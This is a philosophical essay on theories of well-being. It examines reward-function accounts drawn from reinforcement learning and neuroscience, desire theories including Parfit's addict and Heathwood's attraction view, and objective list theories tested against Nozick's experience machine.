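Barto gives two reasons to think that curiosity is part of the innate reward function, and not just a value babies learn because exploring has led to milk. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn any such connection. Learned values also fade unless the original reward keeps turning up, whereas exploring keeps its appeal without one.

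Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and his colleagues have proposed that people find progress in learning rewarding. In a simple version, the reward for a practice session is the fall in the number of mistakes. A pianist who makes 20 mistakes in a new piece, then 12, then 8, then 7, gets rewards of 8, 4 and 1. Once she plays it perfectly, she gets no more reward. Someone trying to predict coin tosses gets none either, because he never improves. This would explain why people are bored both by what they already know and by what they cannot make sense of.

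An experiment from 1957 supports the same conclusion. Dember, Earl and Paradise put rats in a figure-of-eight runway with vertical stripes on the walls of one loop and horizontal stripes on the other. A running rat sees vertical stripes flicker past, while horizontal ones hardly change. Rats that first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, but rats that first preferred the vertical loop rarely switched. When the experimenters then compared horizontal stripes with plain walls, the rats moved towards the stripes, so they were not simply fond of vertical lines. They seem to have got used to one level of complexity and then looked for slightly more.

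If progress is rewarding, a high-scoring life would involve gaining knowledge and developing abilities, and Butlin suggests that other rewards might make achievement and excellence part of it too. But a reward for progress favours beginners, who improve faster than experts. A woman who took up a new hobby every year could therefore outscore one who devoted herself to the cello. Memorising the railway timetable of an imaginary country would also score as highly as studying medicine, provided the person improved at the same rate.

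Researchers also disagree about which kind of progress counts. Schmidhuber emphasises better predictions. Barto, influenced by a 1959 paper by the psychologist Robert White, thinks intrinsic motivation mainly serves to build skills that give an animal control over its surroundings.

Evolution gives us reason to expect that the innate function rewards curiosity, whichever version is right. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues let simulated creatures learn under different reward functions in a range of environments. To find the best function, they scored each one by how well its creatures did on a separate measure of evolutionary success. Barto's main conclusion from this work is that rewarding exploration and play as well as basic necessities can work better than rewarding the necessities alone, because what a creature learns by exploring helps it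 later.

This is encouraging about curiosity but raises a problem for the view as a whole. The simulation scored reward functions by reproductive success, as natural selection does, and a function that does well by that standard may still be bad for the person who has it. Food and company happen to be good for people as well as for their genes, but this has to be argued separately for each item on the list.

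### Where the learner ends

Butlin's first doubt is about what counts as the source of a reward. Textbook diagrams of reinforcement learning show an agent acting on its environment and the environment sending back a reward. Barto considers this misleading for animals, whose brains generate the reward signal themselves. The component that does the scoring, which Barto calls the critic, is part of the nervous system.

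The learner in the diagram is therefore only the part of the animal that learns from reward. Everything else, including the critic and the rest of the body, belongs to the learner's environment. Butlin describes Barto's agents as homunculi, little people inside our minds. An electric current that sets off reward signals is a change in the learner's environment, just as a meal is. Butlin takes Barto's picture to imply that brain stimulation could produce a high-reward life.

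Suppose a woman's reward function gives 5 points to a meal, 7 to an evening with friends, 4 to an hour of progress at the piano, −2 to a stubbed toe and −6 to a day of hunger. On Monday she has three meals, practises, stubs her toe and sees her friends. On Tuesday she stays in bed with an electrode in her brain, eats nothing, and presses a button 200 times. Each press produces the same amount of reward signal as an event worth 1 point, and her brain registers everything else accurately.

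| | Ordinary day | Day of stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward as an event in the world | 3 × 5 + 4 − 2 + 7 = 24 | −6 |
| Reward as an internal signal | 24 | 200 × 1 − 6 = 194 |

Tuesday was a bad day if we count events, because pressing the button brought her nothing that the function scores. It was worth about eight Mondays if we count reward signals. A perfect simulation of Monday, of the kind Nozick imagined, would score 0 by events and 24 by signals.

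A defender of the view will want to count rewarding events rather than reward signals. Barto's account allows this because he distinguishes the two, as Schultz does, and takes no position on which matters for well-being. But the defender needs a better reason for choosing events than disliking the result for Tuesday.

Finding one is difficult because the reward function has two roles in reinforcement learning theory. It defines the best behaviour as whatever brings in the most reward, and it describes the feedback that a learner gets. If the function determines what is good for a person because it sets what her mind ultimately aims at, Tuesday comes out ahead, since in Barto's picture the learner aims at larger reward signals. Butlin identifies people's reward functions using only the feedback role. A defender who does the same can avoid favouring the electrode, but then has to explain why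 the events that teach people what to value should also be good for them.

On De Font-Reaulx's account, a defender of this view could dismiss the electrode's signals as misleading evidence. But the reward function would then no longer be the standard for a good life, because he holds that the mind aims at basic value and not at reward.

### Pleasure as the thing scored

Butlin's second doubt is that nobody knows how pleasure is related to reward. Pleasure might be what the reward function scores, so that food and company count only because they are pleasant. Any very pleasant life would then score highly, even a simulated one, and the view would be hard to tell apart from hedonism. Pleasure might instead be the signal that registers food and company. The function would then score the food and company themselves, and pleasure without them would add nothing. Or pleasure might be one reward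 among several, in which case a pleasant simulation would provide that reward but not the others.

Reinforcement learning theory doesn't settle which of these possibilities is correct because, as Barto observes, its standard version does not include pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The answer matters to a defender of the view, since only the first possibility guarantees that their measure is the same as the hedonist's.

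### Whether people have one reward function

This view assumes that each person has a single reward function. Butlin, citing a review by Nathaniel Daw and John O'Doherty, reports that scientists widely accept that people learn values through several systems. One system might form habits through repetition, while another plans ahead by picturing outcomes. These systems might not share a reward function. If the habit system scored a doughnut at 5 and the planning system scored it at −2, the theory of learning would give no reason to use 5, −2 or their average of 1.5 as the doughnut's score. Barto also allows that a single organism might contain many learners, each with its own reward signal.

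Rolls (2023), in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala*, proposes that a single set of innate rewards and punishers serves both emotion and motivation, so genes would not have to specify two sets. He adds that different rewards must lie on a similar scale so that each is sometimes chosen. An animal that always chose water over food would starve. This is close to what the view requires, because it provides one list and a common scale. However, a scale that evolved to ensure that every need is sometimes met may be a poor guide to how much food, company or safety contributes to a good life.

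Butlin also worries, more radically, that people have no reward functions at all, because reinforcement learning may be a poor model of how they choose and learn what to value. He cites a 2019 article by Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield. De Font-Reaulx counts the same article as one source of what he calls the goal-based view, on which people do have a reward function, but not an innate one. On this view, reward is the achievement of goals that a person has acquired and wants for their own sake, such as proving a theorem or seeing her children flourish.

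Some evidence suggests that people can acquire rewards in this way. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (2026) studied people learning to pursue arbitrary goals. It concludes that when the goals are stable and simple enough to hold in mind, people can learn a consistent link between outcomes and value, and that this link can become automatic. *On the origin of the reward function* also examines how people learn new ends, meaning outcomes that are valuable in themselves, and treats the innate part of the reward function as the foundation for that learning.

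De Font-Reaulx objects that not every ultimate goal can be acquired. Acquiring one seems to be a kind of learning, and on this model learning already requires an ultimate goal to aim at. This is a good argument for an innate starting point, but it doesn't show that only the starting point counts. He also criticizes the purely innate view for treating science and love as mere means to innate rewards such as food and sex. Counting learning progress as an innate reward partly answers this criticism for science, but it doesn't account for a mathematician who wants her theorem to be true and would be appalled to hear that her proof was wrong, even if she had learned a lot from writing it.

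If people start with innate rewards and add goals of their own, scoring only the innate rewards leaves out what the mathematician cares about most. Scoring the learned goals as well would include it, but the measure would then depend on her upbringing and circumstances, which the appeal to an innate function was meant to avoid.

### Reward as the reduction of a bodily need

Another way to get a fixed reward function is to derive it from the body. *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* points out that the environment does not evaluate even food or water, so evolution must have given animals some internal way to do it. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, propose a formula. Each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a setpoint, and an animal's drive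 is its overall distance from these setpoints:

D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here H is the state of the body, hᵢ is the level of one variable and hᵢ* is its setpoint. The numbers n and m set the shape of the curve, with n larger than m and both larger than 1. If an outcome changes the state of the body by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K)

With n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of someone who is only thirsty is the square of the water shortage. A walker who is four glasses short has a drive of 16. The first glass lowers it to 9, for a reward of 7, and the next three give rewards of 5, 3 and 1. A fifth glass overshoots the setpoint and gives a reward of −1. If the walker is also four units short of food, the reward for the first glass is only about 4.3. The formula thus reproduces the familiar facts that a drink is more rewarding to a thirstier animal and that hunger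 makes animals less interested in sex. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* has since applied it to the appetite for salt.

The formula gives odd results as a score for a life. The rewards over any period add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end, because the drive levels in between cancel out. Someone who becomes desperately thirsty and then drinks his fill gets rewards of −16 and then 16, for a total of 0, the same as someone who was never thirsty.

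Keramati and Gutkin show that if later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the behaviour that earns the most reward from a given starting point also keeps the body closest to its setpoints, with later deviations discounted in the same way. Seeking reward is therefore a sensible strategy for an animal, but total reward is still not a sensible way to compare people who start from different points. A man who begins four glasses short and drinks them at once earns 16, while a man who was never short earns nothing. It would be better to measure well-being by adding up the drive itself over time, with a lower total meaning greater well-being.

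The brain also doesn't always reward what the body needs. An animal cannot wait for digestion before it learns, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that it estimates K from taste and other sensations in the mouth. In one experiment they discuss, thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenters then disconnected that key and made a yellow key deliver water instead, into the mouths of one group and through a tube into the stomachs of the other. Only the group that received water by mouth switched to the yellow key. Yet when animals received water by both routes, when they stopped depended on the total amount. Conversely, animals work for the sweetener saccharin although it contains no calories.

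These results bear on Butlin's supposition about friendship. If the brain's reward response to food depends on taste, its response to company may well depend on smiles and tone of voice, so a convincing flatterer may trigger it too.

To account for overeating, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus, T, for very tasty food, which does not depend on need:

r(H, K) = D(H) − D(H + K) + T

Suppose the walker is four helpings short of food instead of water, and T is 2. The fifth helping now earns 1 instead of −1, so he eats it. He stops there because a sixth would earn −1. His total is 25, compared with 16 for four helpings of plain food, so the highest-scoring meal leaves him overfed. A defender of the view could leave T out and count only real needs, but would then be judging the meal by what the body needs instead of by the brain's actual reward function.

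Even without T, a list of bodily needs is too short. Keramati and Gutkin's theory revives Clark Hull's claim from the 1940s that all reward comes from reducing drives, and corrects several of his mistakes. But psychologists turned against Hull partly because some animals explored when they could have eaten. One could add a setpoint for novelty or company, but White objected to this in 1959, arguing that curiosity doesn't reflect a shortage in the body, has no definite moment of satisfaction, and can be rewarding when it increases. Without curiosity, the view loses Butlin's best reason for thinking that a high-scoring life would contain knowledge and achievement. If only bodily needs counted, a patient could score high for years in an empty hospital room, as long as their temperature, blood sugar and fluids were kept at their setpoints.

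## The view that a good life is one in which a person gets what they want

A hospital patient may have perfect blood sugar and still want more than anything to go home. According to the desire theory, his life is going badly if he can't. The philosopher Chris Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, for most desire theorists, the stronger a desire is, the better it is for a person to satisfy it and the worse it is to have it frustrated.

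Getting what one wants is different from feeling satisfied. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives the example of someone who strongly wants not to be deceived. If others deceive him and he never finds out, he feels fine, but he hasn't got what he wanted. Parfit restricts the theory to desires about one's own life. Otherwise, if he hoped that a sick stranger would recover, her recovery years later would improve his life even if he never learned of it, which is hard to believe. But the restriction may exclude too much. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, points out that a fan's desire for her team to win isn't about her own life, yet the win seems good for her.

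The theory's main attraction is that it respects differences between people. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think clearly in torment than be confused and euphoric. Parfit explains that a theory based on preferences can count Freud's life as better for going as he preferred, even though euphoria would have been more pleasant. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, imagines people who have little pleasure but plenty of the friendship, truth or solitude they want, and finds it arrogant of hedonists to insist that such lives go badly. The desire theory also explains why someone might refuse a lifetime of induced pleasure. For example, a woman who wants to bring up her children and finish her research would have to give up both to accept it.

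At best, a brain recording could show what a person wants and how strongly. Someone would still have to find out whether he has got it, since the recording cannot show, for example, whether his friends are deceiving him.

### Desires as states of the reward system

Many philosophers think that to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. If so, a researcher could learn what people want from their choices, without examining their brains. Warren Quinn objected with the example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it, so it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on.

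Timothy Schroeder (2004) and Nomy Arpaly and Schroeder (2014) proposed the reward theory of desire. On this theory, a person wants something for its own sake if their reward system treats it as a reward, meaning that it can trigger reward learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) recounts their example of Juan, an inexperienced dancer who steps backward in sync with his partner and gets a smile. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, he wanted the smile, or something it signifies, such as approval.

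People still have desires while they are asleep, so a desire cannot be a burst of activity. Schroeder identifies a desire with the reward system being organised so that perceiving or thinking of the desired thing would contribute to a reward signal. Pober compares this to a light bulb ready to come on at the flick of a switch.

If the theory is true, a neuroscientist could in principle find out what a mother wants without watching her choices. For example, the neuroscientist could tell her that her daughter has passed an exam and look for a learning signal. But the signal depends on prediction error, so if the mother was certain her daughter would pass, the news might produce almost no signal, however much she wanted it. The neuroscientist would need to use surprising news or find the underlying organisation directly.

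Pober agrees with Arpaly and Schroeder that desires are states of the reward system but disagrees about which states. The system computes both the reward a person is receiving and the reward to expect next. Arpaly and Schroeder locate desires in the first computation, Pober in the second. His example is Homer, who loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult he buys one, his mouth waters as he unwraps it, and he then finds it far too sweet. Since no reward arrives, Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Homer never wanted the bar, though he may have wanted a taste he wrongly believed it would have. Pober thinks Homer obviously wanted the bar.

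Pober's main argument is that desires cause people to pursue things they do not yet have, whereas the brain responds to received reward only once they have them. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected the expected-reward version because a prediction can be true or false and a desire cannot. Pober replies that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but that a person should respond to them differently. If it rains, she should give up the belief, but if she has a machine that controls the weather, she should use it to satisfy the desire.

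Pober's revision matters most for addicts. He and his opponents agree that an addict's reward system consistently predicts more reward from the drug than the drug delivers. Suppose it predicts 10 units of reward from a dose that delivers 4. On the original theory, the addict's desire has a strength of 4, and the other 6 units push him towards the drug without being part of his desire. On Pober's theory, his desire has a strength of 10. Pober applies this to moral responsibility. Arpaly and Schroeder partly excuse addicts because the extra push doesn't come from their desires, and Pober's revision removes that excuse.

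Pober does not discuss what his revision implies about well-being. If satisfying a desire benefits a person in proportion to its strength, the dose is worth 10 on Pober's theory and only 4 on the original. Pober gives the more natural account of what moves people to act, but a desire theorist who adopted it would have to say that the dose benefits the addict more the more his brain exaggerates. The evidence is also open to dispute. Pober acknowledges that he translates Berridge and Robinson's findings about addiction into terms they reject, since they do not think these circuits compute expected and received reward.

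### Why desires shaped by reward need not aim at reward

Reward can shape a desire without being what the desire is for. The reward theory therefore does not imply that everyone ultimately wants reward, or that an electrode could satisfy every desire at once.

Reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that led to it. Suppose a woman thinks that her brother has had a bad week and that a call might cheer him up. She phones him, they laugh, and her brain registers a reward. Similar thoughts will then be more likely to lead her to act. Because these thoughts are about her brother, she may come to want him to be happy without thinking about her reward system. Similarly, natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but few people organise their lives around having as many as possible.

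A woman who wants to keep in touch with her brother has a good reason to refuse an electrode that stimulates her brain's reward system when she presses a button, even if she believes the reward would be large. She can foresee that pressing the button would train her to care about pressing it, and that she would call her brother less often.

This argument is compatible with some people wanting reward for its own sake. Someone who often thinks "this will feel wonderful" just before a reward may learn to pursue the feeling itself. And if the woman did try the electrode, the reward that followed her press would make her more likely to press again. The same learning process could therefore lead her to refuse the electrode before trying it and insist on keeping it afterwards.

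### Parfit's addict

On the simplest desire theory, a person's good is the sum of their satisfied desires, weighted by strength, minus the frustrated ones. Parfit uses an imaginary drug to argue against summing desires in this way.

Parfit imagines offering to inject someone who accepts the simple theory with an addictive drug. From then on, she would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become very painful if she had to wait more than an hour. Parfit guarantees her a lifetime's supply, so she never has to wait that long. The injection and its after-effects are also neither pleasant nor painful, and she would spend the rest of each day as she does now. She would only mildly prefer not to become an addict, because the only inconvenience is having to carry the drug around.

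Suppose her ordinary desires come to a net 8 units a day, the morning desire has a strength of 10, and her wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2.

| Units per day | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary desires | 8 | 8 |
| Desire for the injection | none | 10 |
| Wish not to be an addict | 2 | −2 |
| Total | 10 | 16 |

Over a year she would score 5,840 with the drug and 3,650 without it, so the drug seems to make her life 60% better. A second drug of the same kind would make it better still. But the injection only relieves a desire that Parfit created, and he finds it implausible that this benefits her at all.

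Parfit's solution is to count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Before the first injection, she prefers not to become an addict, and afterwards she prefers to stop being one. Life without the drug therefore scores 2 on this point and life with it scores −2. Her morning desires do not count separately, because she already considered them when deciding what kind of life she prefers.

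Parfit's second argument against adding concerns a choice between fifty superb years and an immensely long life that is always barely worth living. If a superb year is worth 100 and a drab one is worth 1, the fifty years total 5,000, and a drab life of 5,001 years has a higher total. Parfit thinks the short life would be better for him, and that he would probably prefer it whichever of the two he was leading.

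Theories based on global preferences have their own problem, however. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, imagines a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless you divert it onto yourself. After some thought, you pull the lever and die. You most preferred this outcome, so these theories seem to imply that it was the best one for you. Adding up desires instead avoids this result, because you miss decades of satisfactions by dying, but it brings back the problem of the addict.

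### A person who refuses stimulation and then insists on it

Counting only global preferences works for Parfit's addict because she would prefer not to be addicted whether or not she took the drug. But brain stimulation could change a person's global preferences too. Suppose a teacher refuses an implant that would leave her wanting little except to press a button. A surgeon implants it anyway, and afterwards she is delighted and insists on keeping it.

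| Her preferences about her life as a whole | For the teaching life | For the stimulated life |
|---|---|---|
| Those she has before the operation | 6 | −6 |
| Those she would have while living that life | 4 | 20 |

Every number in the table is a global preference, so ignoring her individual desires to press the button doesn't help.

Parfit discusses a less dramatic version of this problem, in which he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. Whichever he chooses, he will be glad he chose it. If only his actual preferences counted, whichever he chose would be the better option. He concludes that a desire theorist should consider the preferences Parfit would have in each case. If he would be mildly glad of the party but very glad of the play, the play gives him a better evening. Parfit does not apply this rule to electrodes, but if we apply it to the teacher, the stimulated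 life comes out better, by 20 to 4.

In his guide to Parfit's essay, Heathwood describes a case that makes this rule less attractive. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. You may never see your family again. But a "complacency pill" will gradually make you want your new life and stop missing the old one, leaving you with fewer unfulfilled desires than you have now. Most people would hesitate, and they would not obviously be wrong to. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* considers a similar pill whose user knows the truth about his new life. Unlike the novelist in Nozick's machine, he doesn't mistake fake relationships for real ones, so false beliefs cannot be the reason for refusing.

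A natural response is to give priority to the desires the teacher had before the operation, which gives the answer most people want but fails in ordinary cases. Heathwood imagines that he has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before the party his tastes change and he wants easy listening. Playing him rock and roll would do him no good, however long he wanted it, so he concludes that past desires do not count. But if only the desires the teacher has at the time count, then once she has the electrode, it is good for her to keep pressing.

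A defender of the teacher's earlier desires could try to distinguish the two cases by their causes, since the man's tastes changed in the ordinary way and a surgeon changed the teacher's desires with an electric current. But tablets that restore a depressed man's interest in food and friends change his desires chemically, and his new desires surely still count. Consent doesn't seem to be the difference either, although the depressed man chose the tablets and the teacher refused the implant. Even if a doctor had wrongly forced him to take them, his renewed friendships could still be good for him.

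### Informed desires and desires about desires

Some desire theorists count only the desires a person would have if fully informed. This rules out the desire to drink from a river when the person doesn't know it is polluted. It might also rule out the teacher's desire for the electrode, if she wants it only because she has forgotten what she enjoyed about her old life.

But she might remember everything and still want the electrode. To be fully informed, she would also need to know what stimulation is like, and she might have to try it to find out, which could itself produce the desire. In his 2006 article, Heathwood objects more generally that a fully informed person's preferences can still change, so we can't always use full information to pick out one stable set of desires. A fully informed person's desires may also not be sensible. Parfit takes from John Rawls the example of a man who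 counts blades of grass, and supposes that this man still prefers counting even though he knows he could do important work in applied mathematics.

One could also require the desires to be rational, as Henry Sidgwick did. But if the teacher's desire is irrational because a life of pressing a button isn't worth wanting, the theory no longer depends only on what she wants. Heathwood suspects that many people who appeal to ideal desires really hold an objective list theory as well.

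Others look at a person's desires about her own desires. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict who wants to take a drug, also wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. Frankfurt used the example to explain free will, but it also suggests a test for well-being that ignores any desire the person would rather not have. This test would exclude the morning desire of Parfit's addict.

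Parfit rejects this test because it would also exclude the desire to be free of pain. He holds that a pain is a sensation that the person feeling it wants not to have, and he cites drugs that leave the sensation unchanged but stop people minding it. Someone in agony would be glad to lose her desire for the sensation to stop, since it would then no longer hurt. If that desire didn't count, her agony wouldn't be bad for her, which is absurd.

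The test might avoid this objection if it ignored only desires that a person does not want to act on. Frankfurt's unwilling addict does not want to act on his craving, whereas a person in agony does want to act on her desire for relief, so the revised test handles both cases correctly. It still fails for the teacher, who fully approves of her desire to press the button. After the operation, she resembles another of Frankfurt's examples, the willing addict, who is happy with his craving and would try to restore it if it faded.

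### Attraction and mere urges

In his 2019 article, Heathwood rejects all these restrictions in favour of another. He distinguishes two senses of "desire". A person has a behavioural desire for something if they are disposed to try to get it. They are genuinely attracted to it if it appeals to them and they view the prospect with some enthusiasm. He argues that only genuine attraction matters for well-being.

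Heathwood gives the example of the last slice of pizza. You badly want it, but you tell your friend you are full, because letting your friend have it seems the right thing to do. In the behavioural sense, you did what you most wanted. But only eating the slice attracted you, so giving it away was a small sacrifice. Heathwood adds that if you took real delight in your friend's enjoyment, giving it away might have been best for you.

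Heathwood thinks Parfit's addict is most naturally read as having a merely behavioural desire. If she injects herself with no more enthusiasm than Quinn's man feels for radios, the 10 units in the table disappear, and the drug leaves her slightly worse off. If the injection really does appeal to her, Heathwood accepts that it benefits her, even if she wishes she weren't addicted. He argues that a harmless, freely available drug is more like a new food or hobby than an ordinary addiction. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on an example that leaves out nearly everything that makes addiction bad.

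The restriction also affects the reward theory of desire. As Heathwood notes, Schroeder allows that a creature unable to feel or move could have desires. Nothing could genuinely attract such a creature, so we could learn nothing about its well-being from a scan that detected its desires. Heathwood is willing to call his own theory a genuine attraction theory instead if Schroeder is right about the word "desire".

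Under Heathwood's theory, whether pressing the button does the teacher any good depends on what pressing it is like for her. It does her good if each press thrills her, but not if she presses because she cannot stop.

Cravings are harder to classify. Heathwood describes a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes. The smoker has a bad month even though he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, because only the cigarettes attract him. But incentive salience can pull someone towards a drug without any pleasure, which differs from both the radio man's indifference and looking forward to a party. Heathwood explains attraction through features such as appeal, enthusiasm and a tendency to view something with pleasure, and a craving might have only some of these.

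*Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare* proposes a different restriction: a desire counts if and only if something about its object attracts the person. An unemotional decision to help a friend could then count, provided something about the friend's happiness appealed to the person. An addict's desire for a drug would count if something about the drug attracts him, but not if he simply finds himself reaching for it.

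### Whether hedonism and the desire theory are the same

Heathwood also argues that the best form of hedonism and the best form of the desire theory are the same theory. He reaches this conclusion by revising each theory in turn.

He first revises the desire theory so that a person benefits when she wants something for its own sake and believes at the same time that she has it. The benefit equals the strength of the desire. If she believes she lacks it, she is worse off by the same amount. This deals with the case of Parfit's stranger, because Parfit never learns of the recovery, and with the birthday party, because the guest of honour no longer wants rock and roll by then.

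Heathwood then revises hedonism. Some people want peace and quiet more than any pleasant sensation, and a hedonist who counted only sensations would say that they do badly even when they get it. He therefore takes pleasure to be the attitude of being pleased that something is the case.

He connects the two theories by analysing this attitude as a combination of desire and belief. A person is pleased that something is the case if and only if she wants it for its own sake and believes it is the case. If a woman wants quiet with a strength of 6 and believes the house is quiet, she gets 6 units of satisfied desire and 6 units of pleasure, because on this analysis they are the same thing.

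Heathwood (2007) treats bodily pleasures similarly in *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*. The warmth of the sun is pleasant if the sunbather wants to feel it for its own sake. Someone cleaning a cut with alcohol may welcome the sting as a sign that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't pleasant, because she doesn't want it for its own sake.

The main objection is that people can get what they want without enjoying it, and can enjoy things they never wanted. Heathwood gives examples of both from his own life. He craved Froot Loops, a sugary cereal from his childhood, and hated the first bite. His wife began massaging his shoulders while he was working, and he loved it, though he hadn't been thinking about a massage. Heathwood replies that he stopped wanting the cereal as soon as he tasted it, and started wanting the massage as soon as he felt it. He also wants to floss his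 teeth and gets no pleasure from it, but he wants to floss only for the sake of his teeth.

These replies work for the examples, but addiction is a harder test. Suppose a man still craves a drug while knowingly taking it, and enjoys nothing about it. If his craving is a desire for the drug for its own sake, Heathwood's analysis implies that he is pleased. Heathwood could answer that by desire he means being in favour of something, and the man isn't really in favour of taking the drug. But desire in this sense is very close to liking, so a critic may suspect that Heathwood has explained desire by pleasure, the order that Carruthers prefers. Heathwood argues that pleasure cannot be the more basic attitude, because being pleased that something is the case requires believing it, and a basic attitude wouldn't require another one. That doesn't rule out that pleasure combines a belief with a feeling.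 His 2019 article leaves open whether attraction explains pleasure or the reverse.

The identity also creates a problem for desire theorists. In the revised theory, believing that one has what one wants is enough, so the novelist in Nozick's machine does as well as a real one. Many people accept the desire theory precisely to avoid this conclusion. Heathwood is willing to accept it, and says that a deceived life may be poor in dignity or achievement without being poor in well-being. For those who disagree, he suggests giving extra weight to pleasures and satisfied desires when the beliefs involved are true. Both theories can make this change, so they would still coincide.

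Without the change, a brain recording that showed how much the woman wants quiet, and whether she believes she has it, could measure her well-being on both theories. The change would also require someone to check that the house was quiet.

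## The view that a good life needs more than pleasure or reward

Heathwood can accept that the novelist in Nozick's machine is as well off as a real novelist. Most philosophers reject this, and many of them accept an objective list theory instead. Their case rests largely on Nozick's machine and partly on a cruder machine that gives pleasure without simulating a life.

### Nozick's argument

Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) and again in *The Examined Life* (1989). In the first version, users come out every two years to choose their next experiences, while in the second, they stay in for life. He asks readers to assume that the machine works, that users forget having plugged in, and that nobody outside needs them.

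Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, reconstructs the argument like this:

1. Plugging in would not be best for a person.
2. If hedonism were true, plugging in would be best for a person.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

Bramble thinks that Nozick doesn't argue for premise 1 but expects readers to find it obvious once they imagine the choice. Nozick did object that the machine's users only seem to do things, and that their beliefs and emotions are not about the real world. In his view, frustrated desires don't explain why this is bad, because contact with reality matters whether or not anyone wants it. He therefore meant the machine to count against desire theory too.

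Another version of the argument, the one that surveys can test, treats people's answers as evidence. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) set out its main steps in *Freebie Problem*. Most reasonable people, told to ignore their duties to others, prefer reality to the machine, and the best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake. Defenders then infer that reality is good for people. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* finds this more convincing than deducing what is good directly from what most people value.

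### Permanent pleasure without a simulated life

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), imagined people who work a few hours a week and spend much of the rest at a switch, sending current to different parts of the brain for the pleasures of eating, drinking and sex. He felt sure that ethics should not aim at this, but found it hard to say why.

One possible reason is that electrical pleasure leads to no further pleasures, though this matters little if the switch always works. Smart also suggested that to call someone happy is partly to approve of his state and to be content at the prospect of sharing it, so we may hesitate to call the electrode operator happy even if he is contented. This explains our choice of words, but the operator might still have an excellent life.

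Muehlhauser (2011), in *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, describes a more extreme case in which scientists offer to give you the greatest possible pleasure for the rest of an abnormally long life, and to launch you into deep space so that nobody could interfere. He reports that most people decline. He argues that people want more than pleasure, so programming a superintelligent machine to maximise pleasure would be a mistake. One reader objected that the greatest possible pleasure would require variety, so the machine would have to simulate a life.

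Muehlhauser's conclusion is about what people want, and people can want things that do them no good. His case still helps show which goods are at stake, because it removes more of them than Nozick's does.

| | Experience machine | Smart's operator | Pleasure machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Varied experience | Yes | Some | No |
| True beliefs about one's situation | No | Yes | Possibly |
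| Real friends | No | Possibly | No |
| Real achievement | Very little | A little | No |

Someone in the experience machine might still achieve something. If the machine lets users do their own thinking, a mathematician could prove a real theorem there. The pleasure machine leaves no room for achievement, but its user could know that she is in it, so someone who refuses it cannot be objecting to false beliefs.

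A person could also refuse the pleasure machine but happily enter Nozick's experience machine. A view that the philosopher Richard Kraut calls experientialism would justify this choice. In a manuscript, Kraut (2024) defines it as the view that well-being consists of many goods, all of them experiences, of which pleasure is only one. On this view, following an argument or being moved by a poem might be good for someone beyond the pleasure in it. Nozick's machine can provide all of these experiences, whereas the pleasure machine provides only pleasure. Refusing endless pleasure therefore counts against hedonism, but only refusing Nozick's machine suggests that anything outside experience is good for people.

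### How objective list theories explain the refusal

An objective list theorist can say that each machine leaves out goods such as friendship, knowledge and achievement. Most lists also include pleasure, so the theorist can accept that some simulated lives are better than some real ones. Suppose a woman's real life contains 4 units of pleasure and 3 units of friendship, knowledge and achievement, for a total of 7. A machine that offers only 6 units of pleasure would make her life worse, but one that offers 10 would make it better. Nozick wanted readers to imagine an ordinary life outside the machine, because almost anyone might plug in to escape torture.

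Critics complain that list theories identify which things are good for people without explaining why. Fanciullo (2020) rejects this complaint in *Reviving Hedonism*, arguing that every major theory of well-being both identifies what is good and explains why. A list theorist can say that friendship is good for people because it is friendship, with no deeper explanation. This may be disappointing, but hedonists say much the same when asked why pleasure is good.

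A list theorist can tell a man that plugging in is a mistake even if it is what he wants most. The standing objection to the theory is that it can overrule people in this way. Peter Railton wrote in 1986 that whatever is good for a person must connect with what she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. He thought that denying this would mean accepting "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". A man might have every item on the list, including knowledge, an impressive career and devoted friends, and find all of it pointless. It seems strange to say that his life is going well for him.

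Bramble rejects Railton's condition because it threatens hedonism too, since a person might care nothing for pleasure. He imagines a retired colonel who despises tender feelings. The colonel's long-lost daughter gets in touch, and to his dismay he begins to feel close to her. Bramble thinks these feelings could be the best thing that ever happens to him. That seems right, but it helps the list theorist only a little. Because the colonel does feel pleasure, the example doesn't show that knowledge or success can benefit someone who gets no pleasure from them.

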